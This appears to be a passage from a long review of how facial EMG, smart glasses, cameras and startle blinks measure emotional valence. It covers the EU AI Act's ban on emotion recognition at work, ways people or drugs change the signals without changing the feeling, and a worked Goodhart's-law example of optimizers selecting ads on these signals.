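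The reported differences between pleasant and unpleasant videos are group averages, and Gjoreski and colleagues describe real-time analysis of individuals as the next step. Their scoring method would have to change, because it scaled each person's readings using the low and high ends of that person's whole session, which aren't available until the session ends. Over a day with several meals, chewing could also set the top of the scale and make every smile look small. At least one author is affiliated with Emteq, which makes the mask.

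### Two electrodes on one cheek

A headset or eye-tracker often covers the brow, so some researchers record only the zygomaticus. Nascimben and Ramsøy (2020), in *A Minimal Setup for Spontaneous Smile Quantification Applicable for Valence Detection*, tested this approach on public recordings from 32 people who each watched 40 one-minute music videos. Nascimben and Ramsøy counted the muscle as active when its signal rose more than three standard deviations above its average in the three seconds before the video. They ignored contractions shorter than an eighth of a second and added up the rest to get the total smiling time.

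Participants rated valence (how pleasant the video made them feel) separately from liking (how much they liked the video). The two can differ, as when someone loves a sad song. Participants also rated arousal and dominance, the feeling of being in control.

| Rating | Correlation with smiling time, averaged for each video | Correlation on single viewings |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | .48 | .11 |
| Liking | .34 | .10 |
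| Dominance | .56 | .03 |
| Arousal | .27 | .03 |

Nascimben and Ramsøy conclude that smiling was more closely related to valence than to liking. With only 40 videos, the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about .20 to .69 for valence and from about .04 to .59 for liking, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference almost disappears for single viewings. Nobody rated how much they wanted anything, so the results can't show whether smiling reflects liking or wanting in the sense relevant to rewards.

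Results from single viewings are also the better guide to everyday use, because a wearable device has to work from one person's response to one event. In single viewings, smiling time accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in rated valence.

A classifier that used more features of the signal did better, separating highly pleasant viewings from the rest with 76.6 per cent accuracy. However, only 36 per cent of viewings were highly pleasant, so always answering "not highly pleasant" would have been right 64 per cent of the time. The researchers divided the 1,280 viewings into training and test sets but did not say whether they kept each person's viewings in the same set. If they did not, they tested the classifier on people whose other recordings it had trained on, and it might do worse with new people. Ramsøy is the chief executive of Neurons, a neuromarketing firm, and Nascimben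 was working there.

### Glasses and headsets on unfamiliar faces

Glasses are easier to wear all day than a headset, but they are poorly suited to electrodes. *Towards smart glasses for facial expression recognition using OMG and machine learning* explains that EMG may be the most sensitive way to track facial movement, but its electrodes have to press firmly and constantly on the skin. The study's OCOsense glasses use optomyography instead. Small optical sensors in the frame, 4 to 30 millimetres from the skin, track how the skin slides as the muscles beneath it contract. The sensors can register movements of a few thousandths of a millimetre, so they may detect some that an observer would miss, but they can't detect a contraction that doesn't move the skin.

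Gao, Kiprijanovska and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Label-Efficient Facial Expression Recognition using Smart Glasses*, report a test of the OCOsense glasses. Seventy-five people smiled, frowned, raised their eyebrows and squeezed their eyes shut on cue, with a neutral face in between. The researchers trained a model on some of the people and tested it only on others, to see how it would do with a new wearer.

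The model identified the expression correctly 91 per cent of the time. This figure is flattering, because a model could get many answers right by favouring the neutral face. Using only the sensors for head movement and position, which reveal little about expression, a similar model still reached 66 per cent. The F1 score is a stricter test. For smiles, precision is the share of reported smiles that were real, and recall is the share of real smiles that the model found:

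F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaging F1 over the expressions gives rare expressions the same weight as common ones. The table compares this average for several systems, including two earlier tests of OCOsense that Gao and colleagues describe.

| Device | People | Task | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCOsense glasses, 2023 | 27 | Four posed expressions and neutral | .90 |
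| OCOsense glasses, 2025 | 55 | The same, plus eating, speaking and teeth grinding | .78 |
| OCOsense glasses, 2026 | 75 | Four posed expressions and neutral | .87 |
| Headset with electrodes and cameras, 2026 | 20 | Six re-enacted emotions and neutral | .51 |

The 2025 result is probably the most relevant to daily life, because the test included eating and speaking. The 2026 test left them out, so its higher score doesn't show that the glasses have improved. In the 2023 test, head movement did little harm, but the position of the glasses on the face made a noticeable difference, which matters because people push their glasses up and take them off many times a day.

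Gao and colleagues first trained their model on unlabelled recordings from 52 other people as they did mental tasks and took breaks. After further training on only 5 per cent of the labelled expressions, it outperformed a model trained on all of them without this first step. This could make it easier to adapt the glasses to new wearers. Four of the nine authors work for Emteq, which makes OCOsense and the headset mask.

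Posed expressions tend to be more exaggerated than spontaneous ones, and it is not yet known how well the model performs in real life. Recognising a posed frown is also a different task from measuring valence, since the model could identify every frown correctly and still not distinguish annoyance from concentration.

Emotions are harder to recognise than poses. In *Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR*, Nierula, Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues (2026) used Emteq's electrode mask, though they work at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and Humboldt University in Berlin rather than at Emteq. They showed 20 people photographs of emotional faces and asked them to call up each emotion before copying the expression. Electrodes in the headset recorded muscle activity in the upper face and cheeks while three cameras filmed the lower face.

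The average F1 on unfamiliar people was .43 with electrodes alone, .41 with cameras alone and .51 with both. Another group had reached .86 with the same mask for five simple poses. The drop is less serious for a valence measure, because anger and disgust are both unpleasant and confusing them would do little harm. But the test used only two unfamiliar people, so another pair might have given quite different scores. The researchers also trained the model to predict the emotion they had asked for, which may not be what the person felt.

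Other glasses use sound. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, describes a pair that uses two speakers and four microphones around one side of the frame to distinguish six states of the upper face. In a laboratory test with 26 people, its average F1 was .92, but the model had already adapted to each wearer in an earlier session. In a brief trial of everyday activities, the system had difficulty when wearers ran or chewed.

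Some researchers have kept electrodes but made them more comfortable. Inzelberg, Rand and colleagues developed a soft, dry electrode array and demonstrated it in a natural setting (*A Wearable High-Resolution Facial Electromyography for Long Term Recordings*, 2018). They focused mainly on distinguishing enjoyment smiles from social and masked ones, rather than tracking valence through the day. Detailed recordings can still require a lot of preparation. For *emg2face* (2026), a project on animating faces from muscle signals, researchers rubbed the skin with abrasive gel, attached two grids of 32 electrodes, taped down the leads and restrained the person's torso to keep the head in view of a camera.

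### Cameras

A camera needs no contact with the face, and most people already carry one. Software can find the corners of the mouth and the brows in each image and estimate how far they have moved. The main weakness of video is that a muscle can contract without visibly moving the skin. *Advancements in Sensors and Analyses for Emotion Sensing* describes a study in which Hsu and Sato filmed people's faces while recording facial EMG. The video readings correlated positively with the EMG readings but were less sensitive.

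Comparing the methods in the same people may put the camera at a disadvantage, because electrodes cover parts of the face that the software analyzes. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* compared a group that wore electrodes with a group that did not. The groups gave similar valence ratings, but the camera's estimates matched those ratings less closely in the group with electrodes. Covering the face with electrodes could also explain some of the difference in sensitivity that Hsu and Sato found.

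A headset hides even more of the face. When Nierula and colleagues tried a standard face-reading program on people wearing headsets, it was right about 16 per cent of the time, close to the 14 per cent expected from guessing among seven categories.

Seeing the whole face does not guarantee a good measure of valence either. *Saliency-guided Emotion Modeling* (2025) related 18 facial movements to viewers' ratings of videos. Raising the corners of the mouth went with pleasant ratings, and wrinkling the nose with unpleasant ones. Lowering the brow, which is the corrugator's main action, was not among the five movements most closely related to valence. Expressions did not always match the ratings, which the researchers attribute to viewers giving only one rating at the end of each video, although expressions change throughout.

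Cameras have produced the largest body of data from real life. *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being* (2025) analysed more than 400,000 short videos of people using their phones. The participants had joined a study of physiological sensing and did not know anyone would analyse their expressions. Smiling rose and fell over the day and the week much as well-being does in surveys.

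People using a phone alone have less reason to smile politely, though they may still smile at a friend's message, as Fridlund would expect. The match with surveys also comes from averaging a huge number of videos. It suggests that smiling can show when a population tends to feel better, but it is weak evidence that a particular smile, or the lack of one, reveals how that person feels. The researchers caution that a smile is not a perfect proxy for happiness.

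### Why startle is harder to take outside

A startle measurement requires a sudden noise, which interrupts whatever the person is doing and is unpleasant in itself. The noise would be dangerous for someone driving and embarrassing in a meeting. Each noise also produces only one blink to measure, and a single blink is very weak evidence of how someone feels.

If a volunteer accepts 15 noises a day and feels bad for a tenth of the time, an average of 1.5 noises a day would fall in unpleasant moments. The earlier example required about 20 blinks in each condition to detect an effect of 6.4 T-score points, so collecting the unpleasant ones would take about 13 days. The result would describe the average of 20 unrelated bad moments, and the blink would have had time to habituate.

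Hartman and colleagues removed one practical obstacle, the electrodes under the eye, by shining infrared light at the eye and measuring how much came back, which changes when the eyelid closes. Participants still had to wear a headset that held the sensor a short distance from the lashes, under headphones that delivered 105-decibel noises. People who needed glasses could take part only if they wore contact lenses.

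Blinks differed greatly between pleasant and unpleasant pictures (d = 1.56) in the 36 people the researchers kept. Almost all of this difference came from the pleasant pictures. Blinks were much smaller during pleasant pictures than during neutral ones (d = 1.36), but did not differ reliably between unpleasant and neutral pictures (d = 0.26). In this experiment, at least, the method would have been poor at detecting displeasure.

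Missing data were also common. The researchers required only a third of the blinks in each picture category to be usable, and still had to exclude seven people. Among the 36 who remained, 69 per cent of blinks were usable, and the share was lowest for pleasant pictures (64 per cent). Small blinks may be harder to score. If so, losing them would make the effect of pleasant pictures look weaker than it was. Someone walking down a street would probably provide fewer usable blinks than someone sitting a metre from a monitor.

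Hartman and colleagues say their method is clearly restricted to the laboratory, but they expect high-speed video to help. An ordinary phone camera may be too slow. They looked for the peak of the blink within a window of 180 milliseconds, in which their sensor took about 180 readings. A camera recording 30 images a second would take five or six in that time, and one recording 240 images a second would take about 43.

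They also suggest replacing the loud noise with a quieter sound, a puff of air or the vibration of a phone or steering wheel. These would be easier to tolerate, but researchers would have to check that emotion still changes the blink in the same way. In one experiment described earlier, probes of 80 and 95 decibels reversed the usual pattern for moderately arousing pictures.

### The EU rule on emotion recognition

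Gao and colleagues advise treating the expressions a device detects as behaviour, not as direct measurements of emotion, particularly at work. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

The Act's definitions appear to cover recordings of muscle activity, although the article does not mention muscles. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric data include personal data that result from technical processing and relate to someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Facial EMG, optical recordings of the skin and startle blinks seem to fit this definition, whether or not they could identify the person.

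Under the Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, detecting an employee's or student's smile or frown counts as emotion recognition only if someone uses it to infer an emotion. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions. The recitals do not mention valence, but they list happiness, satisfaction and amusement as emotions, so scoring how pleasant an employee's feelings are would probably count as inferring an emotion. A simple formula written entirely by people might fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system, even if it served the same purpose.

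The EU AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Outside workplaces and education, it generally permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, so a shop or game company could still use these measures under the stricter rules for high-risk systems.

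## Ways to change the signals without changing the feeling

A person who knows that a headset scores smiles can raise the score by smiling on purpose, but posing a smile may also make them slightly happier. An intervention therefore separates the signal from feeling only if the signal changes while an independent measure of feeling stays the same or changes much less than expected from the signal.

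The independent measure of feeling is nearly always a rating, which can be wrong. People may report what they think the experimenter wants to hear, or call a picture pleasant because it shows something nice, even though they feel little when they look at it. A small experiment can also miss a real change in feeling, so an unchanged rating is weak evidence that the feeling stayed the same unless the confidence interval for the change in ratings rules out a change large enough to matter.

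### Posed smiles

*A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis* (Coles, March and colleagues, 2022) tested whether posing a smile makes people happier. The facial feedback hypothesis is that expressions influence feelings. Its best-known support came from an experiment in which people found cartoons funnier when they held a pen between their teeth, producing something like a smile, than when they held it with their lips, which prevents smiling. Seventeen teams later failed to replicate this result, although a meta-analysis of 137 studies found a small average effect of facial feedback. Coles and colleagues therefore brought supporters, critics and undecided researchers together to agree on a test.

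The 3,878 participants came from 19 countries and took part online. As a cover story, they were told that the study was about movement and mental arithmetic. Each person held a happy pose and a neutral pose for five seconds each, and did two filler tasks, such as tapping a leg. After each task they rated their happiness from 1 to 7. Some people copied a photograph of a smiling actor, others followed instructions to move particular facial muscles, and the rest held a pen in their mouths. Half of the participants looked at pleasant pictures while posing.

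The main analysis covered the 1,504 people who followed the instructions and showed no sign of having guessed the study's purpose. The last column of the table covers only those who saw no pictures.

| Task | Happiness after happy pose minus neutral pose | Happiness after happy pose minus filler tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a photographed smile | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Moving particular muscles | 0.40 | 0.20 |
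| Holding a pen | 0.04 | −0.15 |

Across all three tasks, the happy pose raised happiness by 0.31 points, about as much as the pleasant pictures did (0.30), so posing a smile does change feeling somewhat. But a posed smile is plainly visible, while pleasant pictures often produce facial responses too faint to see. Coles and colleagues did not record muscle activity, but a cheek electrode would presumably register far more activity from the pose than from the pictures, even though both raised happiness by similar amounts. Using that activity to measure pleasure would therefore greatly overestimate the pleasure from posing.

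Biting on a pen comes closest to changing the cheek signal without changing the feeling. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its effect on happiness runs from −0.07 to 0.15, so any gain was probably tiny. Biting also uses the jaw muscles, which a cheek electrode picks up, so the reading could rise whether or not the person was smiling. With looser exclusion rules, the pen did reliably increase happiness, but only by 0.14 points.

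Posing a smile did not reliably reduce anger (−0.02) or anxiety (−0.01) either. Presumably few participants were very angry or anxious to begin with, so this is weak evidence about whether smiling helps someone who is upset.

The meaning of the gain in happiness is less clear. People may infer that they are happy from noticing that they are smiling, or the smile may trigger other bodily changes that contribute to the feeling. If they infer it from the smile, their ratings are not fully independent of the signal, and the true separation between signal and feeling could be larger than the figures suggest. The effect was stronger in people who thought their pose felt like a genuine smile, which fits either explanation. It was also stronger in people who better understood what the study was about, so expectation probably plays some part.

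Small gains might add up if people smiled every day. Many of the researchers doubt this, because mildly pleasant photographs have a similar effect and nobody treats looking at them as a serious way to improve well-being.

### Hidden frowns, botulinum toxin and electrical stimulation

People can also hide an expression. In experiments in the 1990s, James Gross and Robert Levenson asked people to conceal their reactions to unpleasant films. These participants reported about as much unpleasant feeling as people who watched normally, while some signs of sympathetic activity increased. Hiding a frown therefore seems to make people look better than they feel. But people have only partial control over the corrugator, so facial EMG may detect activity in a brow that looks smooth on camera.

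Botulinum toxin stops nerve endings from releasing the chemical that makes muscle fibres contract. An injected corrugator stays weak for several months and may produce very little voltage even when the person tries to frown. Some clinical trials have found that injections between the brows reduce depression more than placebo injections do, which would mean that part of the lower reading reflects a real improvement in mood. But patients can often tell which injection they received by trying to frown in a mirror, and their hopes could then affect the depression ratings.

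Even if the injections improve mood, they damage the measure, because a treated person who receives terrible news will still have a low corrugator reading. The separation test therefore has to check whether the signal still follows changes in feeling, as well as whether the two have moved in the same direction on average.

An injection for wrinkles in the brow might leave the startle blink largely intact, because the blink depends on a different muscle, orbicularis oculi. Injections for wrinkles at the corners of the eyes go into that muscle and could shrink every blink.

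Electrical stimulation through the skin of the cheek can make the zygomaticus contract without any decision to smile. The recording electrodes can also pick up the current, so part of a high reading may come from the current rather than the muscle. In at least one experiment, people reported more pleasant feelings when stimulation raised the corners of the mouth than when it pulled them down. This suggests that the contraction, like a posed expression, has some influence on feeling. But if the experimenter doubled the current, there would be no reason to expect the pleasure to double too.

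### Drugs that shrink the blink

A drug can reduce startle potentiation by making people less afraid, by weakening the defensive response that normally accompanies fear, or by weakening the blink itself. All three can produce the same difference score. The invented figures below compare a drug that halves every blink with one that halves the effect of a threat on the blink.

| | Blink in safety (µV) | Blink under threat (µV) | Difference (µV) | Ratio |
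|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 100 | 140 | 40 | 1.4 |
| Drug that halves every blink | 50 | 70 | 20 | 1.4 |
| Drug that halves the effect of threat | 100 | 120 | 20 | 1.2 |

Both drugs reduce potentiation from 40 to 20 microvolts. We can tell which drug acted on the blink muscle from the blink in safety and the ratio, but we can't tell from these whether the other drug reduced fear or only fear's effect on the reflex.

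#### Diazepam

Diazepam, a benzodiazepine prescribed for anxiety, is also a sedative and a muscle relaxant. In an early experiment, it reduced the extra startle that a light produced after rats had learned to associate it with a shock. Higher doses reduced this extra startle more, but the same doses did not reduce ordinary startle. Results were similar whether or not the rats were trained and tested in the same drug state, so they had not simply failed to recognise a signal learned in a different state.

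Later experiments have made the effect of benzodiazepines on fear-potentiated startle look less specific. *Pharmacological modulation of conditioned fear in the fear-potentiated startle test*, a meta-analysis of animal research, found that these drugs reduced fear potentiation by 1.13 standard deviations and startle without a fear signal by 1.08. Some experiments scored potentiation as a difference and others as a percentage, so a general weakening of startle could explain part of the pooled reduction in potentiation, but probably not all of it.

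Patrick, Berthot and Moore reported in 1996 that diazepam also reduced startle potentiation in people looking at unpleasant pictures. One would expect this result whether the drug made the pictures less frightening or weakened people's defensive response without changing how they felt, so we cannot tell from the blink alone which happened.

In a later experiment, *Cognitive mechanisms of diazepam administration*, the drug made blinks smaller overall, as it had in several others. The paper acknowledges that sedation or muscle relaxation could account for this, but cites an experiment in which blinks were smaller after only 5 milligrams, although people reported no side effects and performed normally on general cognitive tests. This makes heavy sedation an unlikely explanation, but the drug could still affect the reflex without affecting fear. In the later experiment, even the placebo group's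 blinks were not clearly larger during unpleasant pictures, perhaps because few recordings were usable, so the drug had little emotional effect to reduce.

The drug's effect may also depend on the kind of threat. Lissek, Orme and colleagues (2007), in *Emotion regulation and potentiated startle across affective picture and threat-of-shock paradigms*, note that benzodiazepines often fail to reduce startle potentiation when people expect a shock, though several experiments have found a reduction. If a drug reduces the blink for unpleasant pictures but not when people expect a shock, a general weakening of the blink muscle cannot fully explain the difference.

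#### Alcohol and ketamine

Alcohol also tends to make blinks smaller whatever the person is looking at, and this general reduction does not reflect less fear. Its effect on fear seems to depend on attention. According to one theory, alcohol narrows attention, so a drunk person with something pleasant to look at stops thinking about a threat, but one with no distraction may be as frightened as ever, or more so. Startle experiments broadly support this, since alcohol reduced the effect of a threatened shock on blink size mainly when people had something else to attend to. That reduction may well reflect less fear.

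*The effect of ketamine on affective modulation of the startle reflex* shows how easily a change that would have happened anyway can be mistaken for a drug's effect. The difference between blinks during unpleasant and pleasant pictures was 4.49 T-score points at baseline, 2.34 a day after a placebo, and 1.64 a day after ketamine. Only the ketamine figure did not differ significantly from zero, but this is weak evidence that ketamine abolished the effect of the pictures, because the two later figures differ by only 0.70 points and each has a standard error of about 0.75. Most of the fall also occurred with the placebo, so repeating the task probably reduced the signal more than ketamine did.

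### Weakening the effect of pleasure on the blink

*Diminished appetitive startle modulation following targeted inhibition of prefrontal cortex* reports the strongest candidate for a change in startle without a change in feeling. Half of the 40 healthy men in the experiment received rapid magnetic pulses over two areas of the left prefrontal cortex, in separate sessions. The other half received a sham treatment that produced a slight sensation on the scalp. Compared with the sham, the real pulses weakened startle attenuation by 0.93 standard deviations when applied over the dorsolateral area, towards the side of the head, and by 0.75 when applied over the dorsomedial area, nearer the middle.

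Blinks between pictures were about the same size in both groups, so the pulses had not weakened the reflex itself. Mood and anxiety did not differ either. Immediately after each treatment, the men rated the pleasantness of 30 pictures of each kind, and the treatment did not reliably change their ratings. The startle test followed. The after-effects of this kind of stimulation last at least an hour, so fading effects do not explain why the two measures gave different results.

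This experiment appears to pass the separation test. Its weakness is the rating task, which the researchers describe as a cognitive judgement of emotion. A man can recognise that a picture is pleasant without enjoying it. The researchers point out that people with depression often show a similar pattern of reduced startle modulation and ordinary picture ratings, from which some researchers infer that startle is more sensitive than ratings to the loss of pleasure. If so, the startle measure may have detected a change in feeling that the ratings missed.

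The groups were also small. A simple comparison of two groups of 20 has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The researchers compared ratings before and after treatment, which is more sensitive, but they could still have missed a modest loss of pleasure.

The result for the dorsomedial area is harder to interpret because the real treatment also made blinks smaller during neutral pictures (d = 0.83). The reduction during pleasant pictures is measured against those neutral blinks, so it can look weaker even if blinks during pleasant pictures have not changed. The dorsolateral result does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that the brain can register a picture as pleasant without reducing the blink as usual.

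### Changing the feeling on purpose

People can also change their own reactions through reappraisal or suppression. In reappraisal, a person reinterprets what they see, for example by deciding that the blood in a photograph is stage make-up. In suppression, the person holds back the expression, the feeling or the thoughts that go with it. A 2020 meta-analysis found 78 studies of instructions to use these strategies and pooled results from 68 of them, all concerning unpleasant emotions.

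The table gives average effects in standard deviations. A negative number means the instruction lowered the reading, and a dash means there were fewer than five independent samples.

| Measure | Reappraisal | Suppression | Own choice of strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startle blink | – | – | −0.62 |
| Corrugator activity | −0.32 | – | – |
| Heart rate | −0.09 | −0.09 | – |
| Skin conductance level | −0.07 | 0.11 | – |
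| Finger temperature | 0.16 | −0.33 | – |
| Depth of breathing | −0.10 | −0.29 | – |
| Mean arterial blood pressure | – | −0.34 | – |

The effects on the blink and the corrugator were statistically significant. Reappraisal also had a very small but significant effect on heart rate, and suppression had significant effects on finger temperature, breathing and blood pressure. Neither strategy reliably changed skin conductance, and the results for most autonomic measures varied widely between studies.

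The meta-analysis describes the startle and corrugator effects as medium-sized and consistent. The effects were consistent in direction, since corrugator activity fell in eight of the nine samples and the blink shrank in all five. Their sizes were less consistent, with startle effects ranging from −0.09 to −1.04, and the average corrugator effect is closer to the conventional value for a small effect (0.2) than for a medium one (0.5). Most of the startle studies also compared people reducing their emotion with people told to maintain it. Maintaining an unpleasant feeling may make it stronger than simply looking would, which would exaggerate the effect of reducing it.

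#### Reappraisal and hidden expression

A successful reappraisal and a hidden frown can produce the same corrugator reading. The difference is in what happened before the muscle responded:

reappraisal: picture → new interpretation → less unpleasant feeling → less frowning

hidden expression: picture → unpleasant feeling → deliberate control → less frowning

When a person deliberately changes a feeling and the signal falls as a result, the measure has worked correctly. But the signal can also fall while the feeling stays the same, and only an independent measure can distinguish the two cases. The meta-analysis pooled bodily measures but not ratings of feeling. Its results therefore show that instructions change the signals, but determining whether the feeling also changed requires each study's ratings.

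Concentration can tighten the brow, so successful reappraisal may reduce frowning less than it reduces displeasure. Someone who finds reappraisal difficult might feel better but frown just as much.

The instruction to "suppress" means hiding the expression in some experiments and reducing the emotion by any available means in others. The startle results in the table come from the second, broader instruction, so they do not show that people can shrink the blink merely by keeping a straight face.

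#### Regulation under threat of shock

Lissek and colleagues tested whether people could control the blink when the danger was real. They analysed data from 47 healthy adults, who saw unpleasant and neutral pictures in one part of the experiment and the words "SHOCK?" and "SAFE" in another. Three of the roughly 24 threat trials with a startle probe ended in a real shock. Four seconds after each unpleasant picture or threat appeared, a recorded voice told the participants to suppress, maintain or enhance their emotion. A noise followed three or eight seconds later.

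To motivate the participants, the researchers also promised them an extra $50 if they could both lower and raise their bodily arousal by 10 per cent, then paid everyone regardless.

| | Unpleasant pictures (d) | Threat of shock (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in blink, suppress compared with maintain | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Increase in blink, enhance compared with maintain | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Potentiation remaining during suppression | 0.08 | 0.67 |

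People could make their blinks larger or smaller. When they suppressed their reaction to unpleasant pictures, their blinks were no longer reliably larger than during neutral pictures. When they suppressed their reaction to a threat of shock, their blinks were still clearly enlarged. Suppression reduced the blink by a similar amount in both cases, so the difference arose mainly because the threat had enlarged the blink more to begin with.

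About half of the participants said they suppressed their emotion by breathing slowly. When viewing pictures, 30 per cent reminded themselves that the scenes were not real or had nothing to do with them. Under threat of shock, nobody did this, but 48 per cent told themselves that the shock was unlikely to come. No strategy was reliably associated with better control of the blink. People who were good at suppressing their reaction to pictures were no better than others at suppressing their reaction to threat (r = .05).

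Telling oneself that a shock is unlikely should reduce fear, and a smaller blink would then correctly reflect that. A smaller blink during slow breathing is harder to interpret, because the breathing might calm the person's feelings or only their body. Participants rated their anxiety once for each kind of picture or signal, not separately for each instruction, so the experiment cannot show whether feeling changed along with the blink. It does show that people with money at stake can change the reflex when asked.

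### Faking a smile and faking a blink

The startle blink is harder to fake than a smile. Anyone can immediately raise the zygomaticus reading by a large amount, but the participants who tried to reduce their blinks did so by about a third of a standard deviation. The blink is too fast to be deliberate, so a person has to prepare for it without knowing exactly when the noise will come.

Researchers compare blinks between conditions, so shrinking every blink is not enough either. Someone who wants to seem to enjoy an advertisement would need smaller blinks during the advertisement than during neutral material. This is possible in principle, because the participants who followed instructions that changed from trial to trial could do something like it.

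A person could make their startle blink smaller by thinking of something pleasant, such as a past holiday, while looking at an advertisement. The smaller blink would correctly show a pleasant state, but the state would come from the memory rather than the advertisement. A researcher could not detect this from the blink or from the person's rating of how they felt, because the two would agree. Only asking what the person had been thinking about might reveal the cause.

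Recording facial EMG and startle together should help, because different kinds of interference produce different patterns. The table shows the average patterns expected from the evidence above, compared with neutral material.

| Situation | Zygomaticus | Corrugator | Startle blink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoying a picture | Higher | Lower or unchanged | Smaller |
| Posing a smile at an unpleasant picture | Much higher | Possibly higher | Larger |
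| Hiding a frown at an unpleasant picture | Unchanged | Near neutral | Larger |
| Successfully reappraising an unpleasant picture | Unchanged | Closer to neutral | Closer to neutral |
| Taking a drug that weakens the blink | Unchanged | Unchanged | Smaller in every condition |

A smile with an enlarged blink would therefore be suspicious, but startle scores are too unreliable for this to be a good test of an individual. If people's scores follow a normal curve, the effect sizes in the Wisconsin study by Kaye and colleagues imply that only about 65 per cent of people had smaller blinks during pleasant pictures than during neutral ones, and about 81 per cent had larger blinks during unpleasant ones.

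Suppose 100 people smile at a set of pictures, but 10 of them are faking because they find the pictures unpleasant. A researcher labels a smile as fake if the person's blinks are no smaller than during neutral pictures. This rule would correctly label about 8 of the 10 fake smiles, but it would also mislabel the smiles of about 31 of the 90 people who were enjoying the pictures, so roughly four in five of the smiles labeled fake would be genuine.

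Requiring a raised corrugator reading as well would reduce the false accusations to about 16, if errors in the two measures are independent and the posers' brows respond as usual. But it would catch only about 6 of the posers. Someone who can pose a smile may also be able to relax their brow.

A direct test would randomly assign people to show their real reactions, pose a smile or hide a frown, while researchers recorded their facial muscle activity and startle blinks and collected private ratings of their feelings. It would also have to offer money for producing misleading readings, since people with an incentive may find methods that volunteers following instructions do not. Researchers would then need to check their rule for detecting fakers on new participants, because a rule usually looks more accurate in the group it was fitted to than it is in others.

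Comparing groups is more promising. An experiment with about 50 people would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a reduction in the blink as large as the one in the Wisconsin study. If a product made 200 people smile much more but their blinks did not shrink, the smiles would be doubtful evidence of pleasure, even though nobody could say which people were pretending. But mild pleasures affect the blink less than exciting ones do, so the researcher would first have to show that something known to be pleasant, and as mild as the product, does reduce it.

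## What happens when a system is built to maximize these signals

A company that tests 20 advertisements and runs the one that makes viewers smile most is using smiles as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what it cares about. A program that generates 10,000 advertisements and keeps the top scorer uses the same proxy but searches through many more advertisements. Both processes are optimizers, meaning they search for whatever raises a score. Unlike a person faking a smile, an optimizer can produce misleading signals without anyone intending it.

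In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it to control something. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen.

The mildest problem is selection on noise. If a score is the sum of feeling and chance error, the top-scoring advertisement is probably better than average, but chance has probably also raised its score, so people will enjoy it less than the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest form of the problem, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. The top-scoring advertisement is still the best choice, but if score and feeling correlate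 at .5, for instance, the best estimate of the feeling is half the score, with both in standard deviations from the average.

A score can also rise without any change in feeling. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who raises students' grades by changing them, without improving what anyone has learned. An advertisement could raise zygomaticus activity by asking viewers to say "cheese". A film could shrink the startle blink by cutting to a new scene just before each noise, because new pictures tend to reduce the blink briefly. Halving the score would not correct for either effect.

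### A worked example

Suppose a company chooses the video with the highest facial score from a large set. Feeling and facial score each have a standard deviation of 1 across the videos, and they correlate at .5. One video in 1,000 contains a trick that adds 5 to its score without changing feeling. The table shows the average results, in standard deviations above the average video.

| Videos compared | Score of the winner | Feeling from the winner | Feeling if no video had the trick |
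|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 6.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

The highest of 10 random values from a standard normal curve averages 1.54. Half of that is 0.77, so the winner of a contest among 10 videos improves feeling by about 0.8. The chance that one of the 10 videos contains the trick is only 1 per cent, so the trick hardly affects the result.

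The highest of 10,000 random values is about 3.85, so without any tricks the winning video would improve feeling by about half that, or 1.9. But about 10 of the 10,000 videos use the trick. The best of those 10 would have scored about 1.5 without it, and the extra 5 points raise its score to 6.5, well above the best ordinary video. It still improves feeling by only half of 1.5, or about 0.8, so viewers gain no more than if the company had searched 10 ordinary videos instead of 10,000.

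A normal validation study would probably not detect the problem. The trick is so rare that it lowers the overall correlation between score and feeling only from .50 to about .49, and a pilot test of 100 videos would have a 90 per cent chance of including none that used it. Higher scores stop predicting better feeling only among the highest-scoring videos. Videos that score between 2 and 3 improve feeling by an average of 1.2, while those that score above 4 improve it by only 0.2, because about 96 per cent of them contain the trick.

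*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the general case where a measure equals the goal plus some discrepancy. When the discrepancies are normally distributed, Goodhart's law has a very weak effect. When very large discrepancies are more common than very large values of the goal, as with some power-law distributions, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scorers. A rare trick that raises the measure by 5 standard deviations without raising the goal has a similar effect.

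The result depends mostly on how much the trick raises the score and how many videos with it the search finds. If the trick added only 1 point, the best video with it would score about 2.5, usually below the best ordinary video. If it occurred in one video in a million, a set of 10,000 would include an example only about 1 per cent of the time. If every video had it, it would raise all the scores equally and make no difference to the choice. The example assumes that the trick has no effect on feeling. If it annoyed people, the top-scoring video could be worse than an average one.

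A correlation of .5 is generous for these measures. In the music-video recordings, smiling time correlated only .11 with rated valence on single viewings. At that correlation, choosing the video with the most smiling time out of 10,000 would improve feeling by only about 0.4 standard deviations, even if no video contained tricks to raise the signal.

### Hibbard's proposal and the tiny smiling faces

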